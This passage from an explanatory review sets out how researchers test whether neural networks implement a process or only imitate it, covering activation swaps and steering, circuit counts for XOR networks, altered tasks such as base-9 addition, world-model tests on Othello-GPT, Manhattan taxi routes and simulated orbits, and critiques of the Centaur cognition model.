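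In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to be genuine. The experiments with planted pathways show that a search will use a hidden route if one exists. It is less certain how many such routes ordinary models contain, because the test misses abnormal combinations of neuron values that are each within the normal range.

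### What steering leaves open

Steering can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In the toy network, adding 1 to the second neuron raises the output by 2, although this neuron is 0 on every normal input. Similarly, steering along a direction can make a language model write angry text even if that direction isn't what normally makes its text angry.

Larger changes make this problem worse. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, which may take the activations far from anything the network normally computes. The evidence would be stronger if the direction varied on ordinary inputs, small changes had proportionate effects, and removing the direction weakened the behaviour where it arises naturally. The toy network's misleading direction would still pass these tests, so researchers also have to check for disconnected and dormant parts.

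### How many explanations pass the tests

Even without these errors, several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The task was "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, gave these results:

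| What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits (parts of the network that do the task perfectly alone) | 85 |
| Consistent ways to label the neurons in a circuit as logic gates | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Algorithms that matched the network on every swap | 2 of the 2 tested |
| Ways to map those two algorithms onto the neurons | 159 |

In another network of the same size, four of the 56 formulas tested for the task passed every swap. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

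The largest counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two of the labellings differ only in the final gate, and the two versions of that gate give different outputs only when both of the gates before it output 0. No input produces this combination, but a swap can, and would therefore tell the two labellings apart. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, although a network may contain several copies of it. The four formulas are harder to dismiss, because each had already passed every swap.

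Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks, but they are much too large for anyone to count their explanations this way.

A perfect score therefore shows that the imitated process is one of the algorithms that fit the network, given the permitted maps and the swaps tried, but not that it is the one the network runs. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. But column addition and rounding could both be useful descriptions of the same network, so a description's usefulness does not show whether the network adds as the person does.

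### Reducing the errors, and the cost

The best protection is to choose swaps for which rival algorithms would give different answers, as Prakash and colleagues did with "beer" and "tea". For the adding network, the base could be 41 + 38 and the source 47 + 39. If the network adds in columns, swapping in the source's carry should give 89. If it rounds up and then subtracts, swapping in the source's amount to subtract should give 41 + 40 − 1 = 80. A researcher can search for both variables with the same kind of map and see which search succeeds. But someone has to think of each rival algorithm first, and each requires another search. Suitable inputs can also be scarce. Prakash and colleagues had to write their own, much simpler stories because changing one detail of an existing story often made the rest incoherent.

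Testing on held-out inputs catches maps that have memorised particular examples, but only if those inputs differ in relevant ways from the ones used to fit the map, which requires more data.

Comparing a learned swap with a whole-vector swap takes little work because it needs no training. Checking later layers takes more work because researchers must first record those layers' normal activations on many inputs. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalized abnormal activity in later layers during the search. This cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not prevent false successes when they barred the search from the genuine directions.

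Researchers can account for compensation by measuring how later layers change after an ablation, or by ablating several parts together. Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, because a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads.

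## Testing a network outside its training data

Interventions require access to a network's activations and a particular algorithm to look for. Outputs alone can also help show whether a network implements a process or only imitates it, if researchers choose inputs or tasks unlike those in the training data. Two procedures that agree on every training example can disagree on other inputs.

### Where two procedures disagree

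Suppose the adding network has seen only two-digit numbers and we give it 457 + 368. A network that repeats the same step in every column will answer 825. One that relies on heuristics for two-digit numbers has no rule for this problem. But a wrong answer would not show that the network lacks the person's column method. It might implement that method for two-digit numbers only, with separate neurons for the units, the carry and the tens, but none for the hundreds.

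A right answer is also inconclusive, because rounding gives 825 too (457 + 370 − 2). The person's mistakes are more informative, because the person sometimes forgets a carry and this problem has two. Forgetting the carry from the units gives 815, and forgetting the carry from the tens gives 725. The rounding network imitates forgotten carries by sometimes answering ten too low, so it might give 815 but never 725, a difference that no two-digit problem could have revealed.

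The main designs vary different things:

| Design | What it varies | Evidence for the process |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The inputs, such as longer numbers | The network still gives the right answers |
| Altered task | A rule of the task, such as the number base | The network adapts when told the new rule |
| Sequence test | The history that leads to a state | The network allows the same continuations after histories that reach the same state, and different ones otherwise |
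| Inductive bias probe | What the network has to learn next | The network easily learns labels that depend on the state |
| Error and effort matching | What researchers measure | The network goes wrong, or has difficulty, where people do |

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

An altered task keeps the general method of a familiar one but changes a convention. In base 9, for example, each column carries at nine instead of ten. For 47 + 38, 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine plus six, so we write 6 and carry 1, and the answer is 86. A network that adds in columns has to change only the point at which it carries, but one that has stored the usual answer will output 85.

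In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks in this way. They asked models to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to place guitar chords on a retuned guitar. A model might fail an altered task because it has not understood the new rule, so they added a simpler comprehension check to each task. For the base-9 task, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 40 after 38.

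GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals, even though GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 as many as 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it in bases 9, 11 and 16.

These scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable, but a model can still pass an altered task because its training data already contained the alteration. The tested models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Similarly, swapping north and south usually reduced accuracy less than other changes of direction, perhaps because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down. If accuracy depends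 more on how common a variant is than on how hard it is, the model is probably relying on similar examples in its training data.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence that GPT-4 had a method that carried over to the altered tasks. When they made a task harder, its scores on the original and altered versions tended to fall together. But as the numbers being added got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which suggests that it had memorised some base-10 sums. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

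### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows how to do, from performance, how well they do it on a given occasion. Someone who adds well in base 10 will probably make mistakes in base 9, especially in a hurry. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt given enough time. That's plausible for addition, but they did not test people, so their results compare each model only with itself.

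Altering a task can also add a step to it. A musician who has to name the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that did the same might score lower because of the extra step, even though it used the musician's method. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting. That is a fair point about the model's flexibility, but it doesn't show that the model and the musician use different processes.

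The models also judged logical arguments more accurately when the premises were true. Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on whether its premises are true, but people have a similar weakness, called belief bias. So a model's failure is evidence against a human-like process only if people would not fail in the same way. Researchers can check this by giving people the same variant, with similar limits on time and notes.

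A network may also have a process but not apply it. For example, the adding network might use its carrying mechanism only when a problem looks like an ordinary sum. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on most of the tasks, although it made PaLM-2 worse at adding in bases 10 and 16. If extra steps or examples remove a failure, the model probably already had the ability or could build it from abilities it had. If the failure remains, there is stronger but not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the process. Researchers with access to the activations could also swap the carry between two base-9 problems and see whether the answer changes.

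### Histories that lead to the same state

The sequence tests are suited to processes with a known set of states. For example, suppose an agent moves along a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left, stays or moves right, but it cannot move past either end. The history "right" leads to position 2, and so does "right, right, left". A model of this agent should therefore allow the same continuations after either history.

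The history "right, right" leads to position 3 instead. All three moves are legal from both positions 2 and 3, so the next move alone cannot show whether a model distinguishes them. The difference appears a move later, because "left, left" is legal from position 3 but not from position 2.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and looks for sequences that the model allows after one history but not the other. Any such sequence is an error. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, and uses sequences that are legal after the first history but become illegal at their last move after the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model allows after the first history but not the second. Precision is the share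 of the model's own distinctions that are correct. Because networks give every token some probability, a sequence counts as allowed only if each of its tokens has a probability above a chosen threshold.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect Four to show why testing a single next move is not enough. Players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its prediction is a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Because the model treats all histories alike, it gets a perfect score on the compression test but has zero recall on the distinction test.

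Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the full set of legal sequences if it predicts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history. A model can come very close to this standard and still have recovered almost nothing, as the Connect Four model does. The two tests exposed errors in models of Manhattan taxi routes, even though these models nearly always predicted a legal turn.

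Both tests need a complete list of states and rules, which nobody has for ordinary language. They also don't show how a model keeps track of the state. A network that updates the agent's position after each move would pass, and so would one that recalculates the position from all the moves each time.

### Learning random labels from a few examples

When a few examples fit many rules, every learning method favours some of those rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use it to test for a world model. If a network organises histories by the agent's position, it should easily learn a new task in which the answer depends on that position. For the line, their inductive bias probe works as follows:

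1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1. Positions 1 to 5 might get 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1.
2. Draw 100 histories and give each the label of the position it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it a little further) to predict these labels.
4. Record the labels that it predicts for new histories.
5. Repeat this with new random labels, for 100 fine-tuned copies in all, and compare the predictions for many pairs of histories.

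Let φ(*x*) be the position that history *x* leads to, and let m_D(*x*) be the label that the network predicts for *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores measure whether the network respects states (R-IB) and distinguishes them (D-IB):

R-IB = P( m_D(*x*) = m_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(*x*) = m_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

The probabilities are taken over random pairs of histories and random datasets. With the labels above, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" should both get the label 1, because both lead to position 2. A network that relied on the last move might label them differently, which would lower its R-IB. A network that gave every history the same label would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB.

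Because the labels are random, even a perfect network would give two different positions the same label half the time, so its D-IB by this formula would be only about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. After this rescaling, an R-IB of 0.483 does not mean that 48.3% of the pairs matched.

They tested five kinds of network on the line. For comparison, they also fine-tuned untrained networks, which started from random parameters.

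| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |

After training on moves, every network's most probable next move was legal 100% of the time, but a model that always predicted "stay" would do equally well. The probe distinguishes the networks much better. The LSTM, a recurrent network, came fairly close to treating histories according to the position they led to, while the transformer often gave different labels to histories that led to the same position. Training on moves still raised the transformer's R-IB considerably. Its D-IB fell slightly, but each score has an uncertainty of about 0.03, so the fall may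 be due to chance. The untrained networks all had a D-IB above 0.7, so a high D-IB means little without a high R-IB.

The transformer may have computed the position without using it for the new task. Unlike a recurrent network, it can attend to all the earlier moves at each step, and its last layer has to represent only the set of legal next moves, which is the same for positions 2, 3 and 4. Vafa and colleagues found some support for this, since their networks were more likely to give two states the same label if the states had the same legal next moves. If the transformer computes the position in a middle layer and later discards it, fine-tuning might never use it. Probes and swaps in the middle layers would help check this.

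Fine-tuning also changes the network, so it could create the organisation it is only meant to reveal. The untrained networks are a good control for this, because they received the same kind of fine-tuning and had a lower R-IB. They don't rule out the opposite problem, that fine-tuning disrupts existing organisation. Putting the labelled examples in a language model's prompt instead would leave its parameters unchanged, but the model must be good at learning from prompts.

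A learner can also know the states without knowing that the labels depend on them. A person who knew the agent's position at every step might still guess from 100 examples that the label depended on the last move. The probe therefore measures which rule a network tends to try as well as what it has learned about the line. That tendency is useful in practice, since networks that did better on the probe in the board game Othello were also better at learning other facts about the board.

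### Errors and effort

Two systems can get the same score while making different mistakes or having difficulty with different problems. Pylyshyn used the time people take as evidence of their method, and psychologists have since developed many similar measures. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, used such measures to tell people from AI agents. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ detectably from people's.

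They then trained a classifier on measures such as how often a player repeats a choice after winning, which items in a list the player forgets, and the order in which the player clicks on pictures. On the 13 tasks with similar scores, the classifier reached an average AUC of 0.88. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only the scores reached 0.55.

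Some of this difference may come from the setup. The agents received screenshots and returned instructions that other software turned into clicks, so their clicking patterns may reflect the interface more than how they solved the problem. Differences in what a player forgets, or in how it responds to losing, are better evidence of a different process.

### Centaur

Centaur has been through most of these tests. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on the choices of about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. They tested it on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of training, and on tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives the average error in predicting people's choices, measured by −log *p* as in training.

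| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's choice, and 0.56 to 57%. The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. These are successes on altered tasks, though some of the alterations were small. For example, the training data had no experiments with exactly three options of this kind, but it did have some with more.

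In all these tests, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after round 50. The person stays with the first machine until round 55, then switches permanently to the second. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once. But if the model plays the game itself, using its own earlier choices as input, it never switches machines.

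When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines at all. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the learning model they used as their standard, although Centaur had predicted that model's choices better. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must notice that a hidden sorting rule has changed, Centaur made far more errors than people, both keeping to old rules and abandoning correct ones.

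The evidence from a third task conflicts. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found no effect of the number of choices left on Centaur's exploration. Both results may be correct, because the two groups used different measures. But a model that matches people on one measure and not on another has not reproduced how they choose.

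Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' choices, or told the model always to answer "J". Its predictions got worse in every case. Without instructions, or when told to answer "J", it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, but with only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't really understand instructions.

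The first half of this conclusion is well supported. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices. When they removed those choices, Centaur did worse than psychologists' models on some tasks. The second half is weaker because the prompt with the misleading instruction still contained the choices of people who had never received it. A human reader who saw a participant choose other letters several times would also stop expecting "J". A better test would give the new instruction to people as well, or let Centaur make all the choices itself. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute also notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the original text.

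Richardson and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2026 study of moral judgement by Schröder and colleagues, in which small changes in wording altered what a task meant to people but not how the model treated it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* also reports wildly implausible behaviour when Centaur was given absurd instructions or simple variations of experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people, so a good fit is poor evidence of a human mechanism.

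The evidence from effort is also mixed. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is less certain. Binz and colleagues found that uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for people's response times better than uncertainty in Llama's or in the psychologists' models. This shows that Centaur can identify choices that are hard for people, but not that those choices are hard for Centaur. Critics in a news article by O'Grady (2025) point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and gives superhuman reaction times, which is evidence that it lacks human limits on memory and speed.

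Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with people on three tasks by averaging the differences in their process measures, expressed in standard deviations. Centaur's average difference was 0.44, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three agents, so training on human choices had brought it closer to human behaviour. The researchers then trained other models to match the process measures directly. On the tasks used in training, these models differed from people by 0.22, compared with 0.40 for models trained only on people's choices. On other tasks, the advantage disappeared, and the two kinds of model differed from people by 0.66 and 0.62. Even a close match in errors is therefore weak evidence of a shared process if the model was trained to match those errors.

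## World models: board games, street maps and planetary orbits

Board games, street maps and orbits are good test cases for world models because researchers know exactly what state a network should be tracking. In the best-known experiments, the networks predicted almost perfectly, but different tests gave conflicting results about how much of the board, the map or the law of gravity the networks had learned.

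### Decoding and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. Black can play C5 because this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5. The other legal openings are D6, E3 and F4.

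Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, without describing the board or the rule that discs change colour. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without games that open with C5 had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games.

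The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20%.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. Suppose we change the disc on D5 from white to black in the opening position. Black can no longer play C5 or D6, because neither move would trap a white disc. E3 and F4 are still legal, and F3 becomes legal because it would trap the white disc on E4 between F3 and D5. The test compares the network's top three predictions with these three legal moves, and counts the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

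Over 1,000 positions, the edited network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when scored against the changed board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, because the training data contained no such positions.

Editing a single layer had some effect, but the edits worked best when the researchers repeated them in five successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues explain that several layers both build the network's representation of the board and use it, so a lasting change may require editing more than one layer.

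The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This is the equality rule from the same-or-different task, which no linear function can compute. Linear probes trained on the new labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with about 75% for probes trained on black and white. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer also changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.10 errors.

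Part of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with baselines that use facts such as who played on a square and how long ago, but never flip discs. The evidence for a learned board, measured against these baselines, is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses a board, but not how it computes the board. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer squares are empty by then, and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the legal moves. But editing the board in late positions changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use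 both the board and shortcuts.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes some of the rules. In one of them, if a player has just put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This can be wrong, since the disc on A4 may have trapped discs along a different line, and later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Of the 1,036 such patterns in Othello, 75.2% had a neuron in the middle layers that detected them almost perfectly. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on. The most likely explanation, according to the report, is that the network relies on many independent heuristics, though the evidence did not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

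However, a large set of local rules can amount to an algorithm. One reader of the report compared the network to a circuit that adds without passing carries from column to column. When two three-digit numbers are added, the hundreds column receives a carry if the tens digits add up to more than nine, or if they add up to exactly nine and the units digits add up to more than nine. The circuit can check both conditions, and those for every other column, at the same time. Each part of the circuit applies only a narrow rule about a few digits, but a short general description generates all the rules, and together they give the right answer for every pair of numbers of that length.

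Othello-GPT could not work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move, for up to 60 moves. The network has eight layers and finishes working out the board after a given move only in the later ones, so its early layers cannot use that board when they process the next move. Apart from the shortcuts, Othello-GPT matches a normal program for generating random games in that it works out the board and then finds the legal moves, but it does not flip discs one move at a time as that program does.

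In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in every neuron by fitting it with a small decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

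Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. Different patterns, such as a diagonal or a row, can make the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, they ablated the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern. The probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. This suggests the neurons are fairly specific. In most positions, though, the move kept much more of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Singh and colleagues cite research on "flip" circuits that do not fit their kind of rule.

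In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made errors 2.8–6.2% of the time. Previous training on text often made the models worse at Othello.

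Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the activations of different models, with similarity scores of 69–97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes, which seems too generous because models that process the same moves could develop similar activations without representing where the discs are. The comparison also used models that had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24–38% of the time on random games. The replication shows that many kinds of language model can learn to make legal moves, but the board edits are much better evidence that a network uses a board.

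### What the networks carry over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues got less encouraging results with their inductive bias probe, which tests whether a network generalises random labels according to the state. They trained the same five kinds of network as before on 20 million Othello games, and 99.2–99.9% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves.

Training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat different routes to the same board alike. Its R-IB was 0.703, compared with 0.708 for an untrained copy. It also got worse at distinguishing different boards, with D-IB falling from 0.843 to 0.624. The other four networks got better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

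As with positions on the line, all five networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for other pairs of different boards. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board, so the networks had recovered just enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

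These results are compatible with the successful probes and edits. Probes on Othello-GPT read nearly every square correctly, so the activations contained much more than the legal moves. But as in the line task, the last layer may discard information that is irrelevant to the next move, in which case fine-tuning never uses it. The edits would not reveal this, because their effects are also measured only on legal moves.

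Random labels are also an unusually hard test of whether a network represents the board. A network that represents the board square by square has similar activations for two boards that differ in one disc, so it tends to give them the same label. This is a sensible way to generalise, but it lowers D-IB when the labels are random. The test used only ten-move openings, built from different orderings of the moves that lead to one common board, so it does not cover later positions.

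Training on Othello helped when the new task was a simple function of the board. The transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. It can therefore use what it learned about the board for some new tasks, even though tests with random labels do not show this.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes using a model one already has from being able to acquire new ones. On this view, the Othello experiments support the claim that the network uses an internal model of the board to choose moves, but they do not show that it would learn a different game the way a person does.

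The training data also matters. Vafa and colleagues applied the sequence tests, which compare what a model allows after different histories, and found that the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well while one trained on championship games did poorly. When they forced random moves during a game, the first model still played almost perfectly and the second failed immediately. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow. But the championship dataset was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games compared with 20 million random ones, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

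### Routes through Manhattan

In the same 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi trips. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, followed by directions such as "north" and "east" for each street. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers knew only where real trips began and ended, so they generated the routes in three ways. One dataset used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks.

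The models gave excellent directions. For pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96–99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes could also usually read the current intersection. The other tests gave very different results:

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 50% detours |
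|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

In the compression test, two routes led to the same state only if they reached the same intersection and had the same destination. For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1% chance of becoming a detour, about 68% of such routes contain none, which is close to the 69% that the model completed. This suggests that the model usually failed to complete a route after even one detour.

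Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the directions. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. Random mistakes do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to accurate routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

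Yet the random-walk model coped very well with detours, so an incoherent map does not always make a model fragile. The detour test requires the model to choose one legal turn at a time, while in the compression test it counts against the model if it allows even a single continuation after one route but not another.

The random-walk dataset was also much larger, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. But more data alone did not help much. The traffic dataset had 1.7 billion tokens, and the model trained on it was as large as the random-walk model, yet it did no better on detours than the smaller model trained on shortest routes. A driver who always takes the best route never shows how to recover from a wrong turn, so a network can copy that driver very well without learning how the streets connect.

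### Orbits without a law of gravity

A planet's orbit is the ellipse that Johannes Kepler described, with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this shape with a law of gravity. The force between a planet and the sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. One can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse, or by repeatedly working out the force and how it changes the planet's motion.

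In the study that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each system had a star and up to ten planets. The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

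The network did much worse when it had to learn something else about the same orbits. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. When they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

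Finally, they fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
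| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't depend on distance at all. A search for a formula that fits poor predictions can easily produce a different one each time, so these results don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. But if the network had used Newton's law, the search should have found it. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct formula in all five samples.

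A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so positions alone did not give the network enough information to work out the force on the planet. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the formula test by giving the network two true forces from every test orbit. The masses stay the same throughout an orbit, so the network only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about those masses. The search again found a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*.

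### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the network caused much of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so they initially contain no information about which intervals are close together. Even after training, a linear map from the vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network cannot calculate distances well, and therefore cannot calculate the force.

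Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up quickly when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, so the team added noise to the past positions during training to make the networks more robust. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than those that used tokens.

The networks still did not favour Newton's method when they could see 100 past positions. Linear probes read the size and shape of the ellipse and the direction of its closest point to the sun almost perfectly, but were less accurate for the force. When the researchers limited the context to two positions, the result reversed:

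| What the probe read | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

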